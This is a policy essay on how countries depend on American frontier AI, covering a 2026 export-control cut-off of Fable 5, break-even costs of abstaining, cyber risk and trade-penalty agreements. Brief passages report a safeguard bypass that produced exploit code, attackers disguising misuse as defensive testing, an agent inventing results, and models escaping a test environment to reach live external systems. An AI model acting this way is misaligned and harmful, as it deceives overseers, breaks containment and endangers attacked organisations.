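On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order did not require a licence. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for use in cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

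The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

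Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness". Foreign customers had no part in this argument. The government had published no criteria for such an order and at first made no exception for allies.

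On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored that model to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, which far more people had used, remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so the product foreign users got back was slightly less convenient.

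Washington also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to organisations that the government had approved, around 20 of them according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them". The White House then cleared a general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

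Withholding a new model does much less damage than withdrawing one already in use, because no work stops. By the delay formula in the previous section, a country that received every model 13 days late would lose about 0.04% of its income if AI adds 1% a year, and just under 0.4% if it adds 10%. Uncertainty about release conditions may matter more to foreign buyers than the delay. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its "voluntary framework" in early August but declined to publish it, so a foreign company planning a product around the next American model cannot look up the conditions for its release.

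### Whether it was coercion

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have been a legitimate or a misguided response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The order also cut off American companies, which supports that reading, because a government trying to put pressure on France would not normally begin by doing that.

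The motive offers less reassurance about the next cut-off. Foreigners had some protection in June because Anthropic could not separate them from Americans, so the order harmed the US too. HSF Kramer points out that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers learn to sort their users by nationality, Washington could cut off one country without American customers noticing, which would make it easier to use access as a threat.

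A producing country can also use its control over access to win concessions without cutting anyone off. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski expect other countries to face similar terms. They note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them good reason to resist cut-offs. In June, however, the company complied despite objecting.

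### From chips to running models

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it later extended the restrictions to other countries that might pass them on to China. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips fairly freely. Countries under an arms embargo could get almost none. Every other country faced a cap on the total computing power it could import, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) describes as unprecedented.

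The rule was also the first to control model weights, but only those of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover open models, as Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* explains. Allies in the middle group protested. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

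Under the three-tier rule, a government could at least find out which group it was in and plan accordingly. The June letter applied to the use of a running model, not to shipments of chips or copies of weights. Canada, Germany and Japan had all been in the top group in 2025, but they lost access along with everyone else.

Its legal basis was shaky. The Commerce Department restricted every foreigner by relying partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, such as China and Russia. It had also said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to say the technology has left the country. The government could reply that a customer can use a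 model's answers to train a copy of it.

A foreign customer could not rely on a court to settle this in time. Legion, an American legal-technology firm with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the cut-off. The controls ended a week later.

### What foreign users lost

No study appears to have measured any foreign country's losses from the June cut-off. The losses are documented only in complaints that give no figures. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, Fortune (2026) reports. The European game developers' federation, EGDF, said studios had to "adapt overnight" in testing, translation and design.

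These accounts are plausible, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. A hospital could have started trying it out in that time, but hardly any organisation could have rebuilt its work around it.

The only measured effect concerns programmers. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 GitHub developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, throughout. During the suspension, the share of the Fable users' proposed code changes that named Fable fell from 82% to under 1%, and about three quarters named Opus 4.8 instead. The share of proposals that entered the project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable available, with a margin of error from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers made 4.8 proposals a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

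The measure could not have detected much improvement, because about 93% of proposals already succeeded before Fable came out. In a sample Hua checked, 95% of the successful proposals had been accepted by their own authors. A better model might have saved hours or produced cleaner code without changing either number. Hua also does not report results separately for users outside the United States.

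The study is still useful evidence that losing the best model for a few weeks has little effect on programmers if they can easily switch to the second-best. This fits the small frontier premium that open-weight models suggest. The study doesn't show what would happen if a country lost every American model at once. Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 comes closer to that, but it covered only one, much weaker product.

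### When the risk of a cut-off justifies abstaining

A long cut-off could leave a country worse off than if it had never used AI. An insurer that has used AI for years may have let its claims handlers go and cancelled its old software. If it then lost access, it would need months to return to its old way of working, while a competitor that never adopted AI would carry on.

Suppose a country would have an income of 100 without AI, and using it adds 3 a year after fees. If a foreign government cuts off all of its AI, income falls to an annual rate of 91. The country is then losing 12 a year compared with continued use, made up of the 3 that AI was adding and a further 9 from disruption. A country that never adopted AI stays at 100 throughout. (All of these numbers are invented.) Abstaining pays on average when the expected loss from cut-offs exceeds the yearly gain, so:

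break-even probability = yearly gain from using AI ÷ loss from one cut-off

A six-month cut-off costs half of 12, or 6. Abstaining therefore pays only if the chance of such a cut-off is above 50% (3 ÷ 6) every year. The table also includes a country where AI adds only 1 a year but a cut-off still reduces income to 91.

| Length of cut-off | Loss if AI adds 3 | Abstaining pays above | Loss if AI adds 1 | Abstaining pays above |
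|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 0.6 | 4.8 cut-offs a year | 0.5 | 1.9 cut-offs a year |
| Six months | 6 | 50% a year | 5 | 20% a year |
| One year | 12 | 25% a year | 10 | 10% a year |

Short interruptions are a poor reason to abstain. If every American model disappeared for 19 days at a time, this would have to happen almost five times a year to cancel out a gain of 3. For abstaining to make sense, an ally of the United States would have to expect to lose all its AI for a year about once every four years, which seems far too pessimistic. A government that expects American sanctions might reasonably put the risk much higher.

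Where AI adds only 1, the break-even probability is much lower. AI that does a job slightly more cheaply than the staff it replaced saves little each year, but the staff may be just as hard to rehire. A government could therefore use AI widely but keep it out of a few services, such as ambulance dispatch, where it saves little money and a sudden stop would be dangerous.

Even a permanent cut-off does not necessarily make abstaining the better choice. Once the country has readjusted, it is in the same position as one that never used AI, except that it has kept the gains from the earlier years. If readjusting costs 15 in total and using AI gains the country 3 a year, five years of use cover the cost. Abstaining would have been better only if the cut-off came before five years had passed.

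The formula treats a large loss as no worse than a series of small ones that add up to the same amount. Most governments would consider the large loss worse, so they might abstain at a lower probability of a cut-off than the formula suggests. That probability is likely to rise as models improve, because the capabilities that make a model valuable abroad can give the producing country a reason to restrict it. The June order, for example, concerned a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. A cut-off could also leave a country's cyber defenders without the best AI while its attackers still had it.

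A country can reduce the loss by keeping a second system ready, as most of Hua's programmers roughly did by switching to Opus. If a fallback cut the disruption in the example from 9 to 3 and AI's yearly contribution stayed at 3, the loss from a year-long cut-off would fall from 12 to 6, and the break-even probability would double to 50%. The cost of the fallback would have to be subtracted from the yearly contribution of 3.

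### Why Europe built Galileo

European governments faced a similar risk with GPS, the American satellite navigation system, and none of them gave up satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. It then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The European Union approved development of its own system, Galileo, in 2002, despite American objections. Russia revived its GLONASS satellites and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of these alternatives at tens of billions of dollars.

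Europe spent this money even though the United States was its ally and had not cut it off. It was responding to the possibility of a cut-off, since an American promise never to impose one was hard to believe while the United States still had the power to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski think American promises about AI are even less credible, because private companies control the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. After the June cut-off, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

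Duplicating frontier AI would be harder than the Galileo precedent suggests. Galileo began service in 2016, fourteen years after its approval, and was still useful because positioning does not go out of date, whereas an AI model is well behind the frontier after fourteen months. A country that wanted its own frontier model would have to keep paying for new ones, while satellites last for a decade or more. Switching AI models is also harder than switching satellite systems. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most phones used GPS and the other systems instead, but a company that changes its AI model has to test its work again.

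### China's power over its open models

A government can reduce its dependence on Washington by running Chinese open-weight models, and the June cut-off made them more attractive. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers now want less erratic suppliers and that no country can suddenly ban an open model. There is little evidence yet on how many have switched. Fable 5's share of its former users' proposals recovered to only 27% in the two weeks after its return. But Anthropic also began charging extra for it on many plans after 7 July, so distrust may not be the reason.

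CEPA is right about copies that users have already downloaded. American controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed too, because anyone could copy the software almost for free. But Beijing can stop its companies from publishing the next model. Compliance Week argues that small additions to rules China published in 2023 would let Beijing control who receives a finished model and whether the weights leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might impose such controls if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Beijing could also order companies such as Moonshot to stop serving foreigners over the internet, which would work as quickly as the American order did.

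If Chinese releases stopped, a country that runs its own copies would feel the harm only gradually, as its models aged. Unlike Fable's users, it would therefore have time to find another supplier or adapt the models it already had.

The United States also has some power over access to Chinese models. In July 2026, while Washington was considering restrictions on them, 179 founders and companies wrote to the government to defend access to open models, and a coalition including Microsoft and Nvidia published a similar statement two days later. Washington did not impose the restrictions, but an American ban could have pressured allies to adopt their own. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights they have lawfully obtained and keep enough computing capacity to run them, rather than assume that a download site will still be available.

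## Which harms a country avoids by abstaining and which reach it anyway

A foreign government can't disrupt a country's hospitals or tax offices by cutting off their access to frontier AI if they have never used it. A country that doesn't use frontier AI can also avoid some errors and job losses, and one that doesn't host data centres can avoid some demand for electricity and water. But criminals and spies can attack a country with AI whether or not it uses any, and it would suffer along with everyone else if a foreign developer lost control of a powerful system.

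| Harm | Does abstaining avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Losing a foreign AI service | Yes |
| AI errors in public services | Mostly, but contractors may still use AI |
| Job losses | Only where firms don't compete with foreign ones |
| Power and water for data centres | Yes, by not hosting them |
| Cyberattacks and misuse of open-weight models | No |
| Foreign military advantage | No |
| Financial shocks | No |
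| Loss of control over advanced AI | No, with rare exceptions |

### What abstaining can prevent at home

A foreign AI service can fail for financial as well as political reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that developers have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, so a loss of investor confidence could close a service. They think a buyer would probably take over a failing developer, but the service's prices and pace of improvement could change. A benefits office that keeps its own staff and procedures avoids this risk, but it probably still depends on American office software and cloud services.

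A country that abstains also avoids some failures of unreliable systems. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading models still struggled to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

Nobody seems to have added up the damage from AI for a whole country. The best-documented large failures involve older software. A ban on frontier AI would not have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme, which estimated people's earnings by simple averaging and unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A ban can also miss AI use by contractors. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government after using AI on the report, which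 was found to contain invented references.

The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll data that by mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT appeared. Both studies cover much weaker models than today's.

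A ban protects a council clerk better than a call-centre agent whose customers are abroad. Suppose AI would eliminate 4% of a country's jobs, and a quarter of those are in firms that compete with foreign ones. A ban then saves 3% of jobs. If wages are 60% of national income and these workers earn average pay, they would otherwise lose 1.8% of national income. (The job figures are invented.)

In the IMF's high scenario, AI raises the income of a country like Italy by 3.0% by the tenth year. The people who gain could replace all the pay lost by workers who lose their jobs and still keep 1.2%. In the low scenario they gain only 1.1%, which is less than those workers lose, so the ban would leave the country better off, but only for as long as the workers would have stayed unemployed.

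Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. The world average was about 1.5%, only part of which was for AI. Data centres use less water than the public debate suggests. Those in the United States directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly what US public water systems supply in half a day, although one large site can strain a dry town's supply.

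### The strongest case for abstaining

The case for abstaining is strongest if AI adds little to income, fails in ways that are expensive to repair, and improves slowly. If the low estimates of its benefits are right, those benefits could then be smaller than the costs of unemployment and errors. If AI adds 1% a year to output, waiting a year costs about 1% of income, which a government might reasonably pay to see how well AI works in other countries' hospitals and courts.

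Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that supports waiting. Evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may choose the wrong rules, while one that acts late may leave people unprotected. A country that abstains for a few years can watch what happens elsewhere and copy what worked, and it has fewer systems to remove if something goes badly wrong.

Even Leicht, who argues against this strategy, accepts that a country outside the frontier could remain stable and keep getting richer. He doubts that it could easily come back. Firms without good AI would struggle to compete, so the government would have to protect more and more of the economy from imports. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and then returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with. An ageing European country that shut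 out AI would probably grow more slowly.

Leicht also thinks protecting jobs can make the eventual losses worse. In his interview with Reed, he gives the example, not meant as a forecast, of a country that holds unemployment at 5% for another year or two until its firms fail, and then faces 15%. The OECD and Harvard study gives a milder picture, but its model leaves out unemployment.

A government also has to decide before it knows how useful AI will be. If AI added 10% a year to output, a country that waited five years would end up with 38% less income than if it had adopted AI at the start. The argument for abstaining is therefore stronger for particular services than for a whole economy. An office that decides who loses a disability benefit may save little by using AI, and the people it wrongly refuses cannot get the benefit anywhere else.

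### Cyberattacks on countries that use no AI

A country that abstains from frontier AI can still be attacked with it, because the attacker only needs the target to have computers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and published the details two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group presented the work to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive testing, then used the agent against about thirty companies and government bodies.

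The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Few of the intrusions succeeded. The AI also exaggerated and invented results, so the operators had to check its work. Independent analysts noted that the tools were mostly ordinary and that the new element was how much work a few people could direct.

Official tests since then show how fast the underlying ability has grown. The first and third rows come from Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of assessments by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and by British and American testing institutes. The other rows come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

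| Reported in 2026 | Models | Result on simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best public models | Completed over half of an attack, up from almost none 18 months earlier, for about £65 an attempt |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | First to complete AISI's small, weakly defended network |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts; the best closed models managed six or seven |
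| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Completed AISI's hardest network in every finished run |

The December network had stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never completed it. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore measure what the models can do under favourable conditions, and criminals may not get the same results against a bank.

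Attacks outside the laboratory have changed more slowly. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise", according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

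The European Commission, which was among the victims, detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October, as Martin reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). The attack disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days, partly because the Commission took some systems offline to protect them. A ban on AI in the Commission's own offices would not have stopped the attackers.

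In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but does not think AI has changed what they want. If attackers try five times as often, a country has to cut their success rate by four-fifths to keep the number of break-ins the same. For now it can probably achieve much of that cut without AI, because nearly every attack the NCSC had seen exploited weaknesses that ordinary good practice would have fixed.

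### Why poorly equipped defenders lose most

An abstaining country gets some of the benefits of AI-assisted defence for free. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, according to RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. Once the developers fix them, everyone who updates the browser is safer. But somebody has to install the updates, and attackers can study each one to learn what to look for on machines that don't have it yet. The maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month this autumn.

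Nobody abroad will check a country's own tax software for security flaws. Britain used frontier AI to search live government networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). IBM has found that organisations that use AI and automation extensively in security save an average of over $2 million per breach. Those organisations probably also have more money and better staff, so AI may explain only part of the savings.

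Woodward and Rogoyski draw on research about "trailing-edge" organisations, which have small budgets and old systems. AI helps their attackers, but these organisations lack the staff and equipment to use it in defence. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the same reasoning to countries. Even before AI could do much of the work of an attack, Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware.

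The argument is probably stronger for the future than for the present. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, explains that an attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in worked, whereas a defender's AI may block the wrong connection and shut down the business it is protecting. A person therefore still has to approve risky actions. A country that refuses AI loses little automatic protection today, because no country has much of it.

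Defenders own their networks and can change them, so the NCSC expects them to keep the advantage in the long run, provided they invest. Britain has set aside £130 million for two AI defence projects, less than 0.005% of its GDP. An abstaining government could exempt its cyber defenders from a ban at a similar cost, if a producing country would sell to them. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that early access to Mythos Preview went to a consortium whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. Leicht notes that the first list of those given access included no firm or government from outside the United States.

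Countries can also help one another without using frontier AI, by sharing warnings and sending specialists after an attack. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

### Open models, armies and markets

Criminals abroad can use open-weight models to write convincing messages in the local language or to fake a relative's voice, and a government cannot recall a model they have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues find that such fraud is well documented but have little systematic data on how common it is. A domestic ban mainly stops people who obey it, and it may leave residents worse at recognising AI fakes because they would have less experience of what AI can produce.

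The danger from biological weapons is much less certain but far more serious. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Someone who controls a copy of an open-weight model may be able to remove its safeguards, and a country's ban on the model would not keep out an epidemic.

Rival armed forces will also use AI, even if a neighbouring country abstains. Leicht compares countries outside the frontier to a navy whose sailing ships meet steel-hulled steamships. The comparison holds only if frontier AI will matter as much as steam did, and there is little public evidence of that so far. An abstaining government could exempt its armed forces, but they would have few local suppliers or recruits who knew how to use AI. A NATO member could instead rely on its allies, since the alliance bought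 an AI-based command system in 2025.

Financial shocks also reach a country that abstains. A fall in American AI shares could raise its borrowing costs even if it uses no AI and owns none of those shares.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. The incidents so far have been much smaller. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for users around the world. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached outside systems during security tests that summer.

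Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who ran the OpenAI test rather than the models, because the models pursued the goal they had been given and the staff had not enforced any boundaries. Other countries can take only limited comfort from this, since they have no say in how an American company isolates its tests. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

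Most countries have no frontier project to cancel, so abstaining can reduce this risk only by depriving foreign developers of customers. If development slows in proportion to revenue, the effect is:

delay ≈ country's share of developers' revenue × time until the dangerous system would arrive

In a hypothetical example, if a country that supplies 1% of AI developers' revenue opted out, it would delay a system due in three years by about 11 days. The actual delay would probably be closer to zero, because computing power is scarce and developers could sell the same capacity to other customers.

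A chokepoint supplier could do more, but by refusing to sell its products rather than by refusing to use AI. If the Netherlands stopped exporting advanced lithography machines, chipmakers would still have the ones they own, so chip production would level off and the supply of computing power would grow more slowly for some years. The Netherlands would face American retaliation. The delay would make AI safer only if developers or governments used the time for that purpose, and refusing to sell to only one bloc might mostly help the other.

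A small country could also matter as the first member of a coalition. If its decision raised by 2 percentage points the chance of an agreement that delayed dangerous systems by two years, the expected delay would be about 15 days, more than the direct effect. But it would probably have more influence by proposing an agreement than by quietly banning AI at home, and it could make the proposal while still using AI.

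### Whether outsiders bear the risk without the benefit

Leicht generalizes from these cross-border harms, warning that a country without its own frontier AI may "capture the risks while failing to reap the benefits". He assumes that AI progress continues or accelerates, that American developers take most of the profits, and that AI comes to dominate the economy and relations between states.

The evidence on cyberattacks supports the first half of his warning, since the risks reach countries without an AI developer. But they also reach the United States and China, and a country that doesn't use AI at least avoids some failures at home.

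The second half is too pessimistic about countries that buy AI. In the WTO's projections, net importers of AI services gain almost as much as net exporters. These projections assume that importers can keep buying, which Leicht doubts. He points to the spring of 2026, when a few American firms had the strongest model about two months before anyone else, and expects the advantage from such delays to compound. But he concedes in the interview with Reed that a short lag may not matter much yet. A European manufacturer that learns of a new material a few months late loses little if its product takes two years to reach the market anyway.

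His description is much more accurate for a country that refuses to use AI. Such a country would gain little from other countries' AI through trade, although it would also benefit from safer software and new medicines. It would still face nearly all the cross-border risks.

Leicht's deeper worry is relative decline. If an abstaining country grows by 1.5% a year, it will be 35% richer after twenty years. It will still have fallen 18% behind other countries if AI adds 1 percentage point a year to their growth, or 85% behind if AI adds 10 points. Its people could live well by present standards, but their government would find it much harder to pay for defence, keep ambitious young people from leaving or refuse a demand from a larger country.

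### Resilience and the pace of institutions

Leicht's warning depends on a lead in AI turning quickly into a lead in wealth and power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Patients might then gain more from a regulator that learns to run trials faster than from a slightly better model.

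*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. If the comparison holds, an abstaining country has more time than Leicht fears. The slow spread of electricity through factories supports this view, though AI could still spread faster.

Kapoor and colleagues do not recommend abstaining. They accept that slowing change can buy time to shape it, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A ban fits their argument only if the government uses the time to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and prepare for AI's arrival.

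Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. It could mean tested backups, a second way to make payments, and hospital staff who can work when the computers fail. These measures help no matter who built the AI or what went wrong, so they suit countries with no influence over developers. However, Kapoor and colleagues are announcing a new research organisation and have not yet shown how much harm such measures would prevent.

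Slow institutions are also less reassuring about crime, because a hospital may need years to approve and learn a new system, while a criminal group can start using one the same day. AI could therefore bring more harm than benefit at first, even to countries that adopt it. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's December results, warns that the risks have changed for all organisations, including those that use no AI.

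## What it costs to stay outside international AI agreements

AI developed abroad can harm a country that does not use it, so even that country has a reason to want international rules. At the end of 2026, a country loses very little by staying outside international AI agreements, because none of them penalises countries that do not join. Several proposals would change that by restricting non-members' trade or their supply of chips.

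### Sharing AI and restraining it

Governments can agree to share AI by giving one another chips, models, training or money. A country outside the agreement goes without these, and its loss depends on how much of its access to AI the members control. In the IMF's high scenario, a country like Italy would lose about 1.5% of its productivity by the tenth year if its access to AI fell from full to half. Membership of a group that controlled half its access would therefore be worth roughly that much.

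Governments can also agree to restrain AI, for instance by limiting the computing power developers may use to train a model. If this prevents a disaster, outsiders are as safe as members. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restraint spares every country an expected loss of 1% of income and that complying costs each member 0.3%. Members end up 0.7% better off and an outsider 1% better off. Every country gains from the agreement, but each would gain more by staying out while the others comply. An outsider could gain even more if developers moved there to escape the limits.

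A restraint agreement therefore has to penalise outsiders or offer members something extra. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the other members promised to share civilian nuclear technology. Several AI proposals would offer chips in the same way.

### How large a penalty has to be

International climate agreements have the same weakness. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries that adopt a minimum carbon price put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that do not. He tested this in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, countries stayed only in agreements that required very little of them. A small tariff was enough to keep a large group of countries cutting their emissions substantially, though this became harder as the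 required carbon price rose.

In its simplest form, a country joins the club if:

cost of complying < tariff × exports to members

If a country's exports to members are worth 30% of its GDP and members charge a 5% tariff, staying out costs it at most about 1.5% of GDP (5% × 30%). Joining pays if the country can comply for less than that. If its exports to members are worth only 10% of GDP, staying out costs at most about 0.5% of GDP.

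The country loses the full 1.5% only if its exporters cut their prices enough to absorb the whole tariff. If foreign customers pay part of it, or the exporters find buyers elsewhere, the loss is smaller. (The formula leaves out unemployment in firms that lose orders.)

The limit rises as the club grows. In this example, a country's total exports are worth 40% of its GDP and the tariff is again 5%.

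| Share of exports that members buy | Exports to members, as a share of GDP | Most a country should pay to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 2.0% |

If complying would cost this country 1.2% of GDP, it should stay out while members buy half its exports and join once they buy more than 60%. Joining raises the limit for its trading partners, so one new member can bring in others. The club stops growing when complying would cost every remaining outsider more than its limit. The actual loss probably rises faster than in the table, because each new member leaves an outsider with fewer places to sell without the tariff.

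A country with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models, so even a tiny tariff would make joining worthwhile. The United States and China would give up far more, and tariffs would hurt them less. American exports are worth about 11% of GDP and Chinese exports about 20%. If every other country put a 5% tariff on those exports, the United States would lose at most roughly 0.5% of GDP and China 1%. Even in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds 1.6% to American GDP by 2030. A tariff of this size therefore could not persuade Washington to give up much of that gain, so the United States would have to want the restraint for its own safety.

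Members can increase the pressure by reserving access to AI for themselves:

cost of complying < tariff × exports to members + value of access reserved for members

For a country like Italy, losing half its access to AI would cost about as much as a 5% tariff on exports worth 30% of GDP. But a country that has chosen not to use AI would hardly be affected by losing access, so the tariff would be the only part of the penalty that mattered to it.

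### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The best-tested penalty of this kind is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exporting CFCs to them from 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-members. Non-members that could show they were following the treaty's rules were exempt, so a country could avoid the penalty without signing.

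Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls it "arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history".

The trade ban was only one reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Substitutes for CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap, and some CFC manufacturers could expect to profit from selling the substitutes. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Because both waited until the fund existed, the money probably mattered to them at least as much as the threat of a trade ban.

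The treaty also required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Most of a country's AI-assisted exports, from translations to car parts, would likewise contain no AI.

Another reason AI is harder to restrain than CFCs is that frontier AI has no comparable substitute. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, so a country that complied with the Montreal Protocol lost little. An agreement that severely restricted frontier AI would therefore need much larger penalties than the protocol did.

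### AI proposals that copy the idea

In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, whose AI laws met common standards. Certified countries would refuse goods from uncertified countries if AI had been used in the supply chain, and could also stop selling those countries AI chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, traces this use of trade to research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include a way to enforce them.

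Aviation and banking already have arrangements like this, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Governments close their airspace to flights from places that lack certification from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Many countries also follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) without being full members, because they consider it in their own interest.

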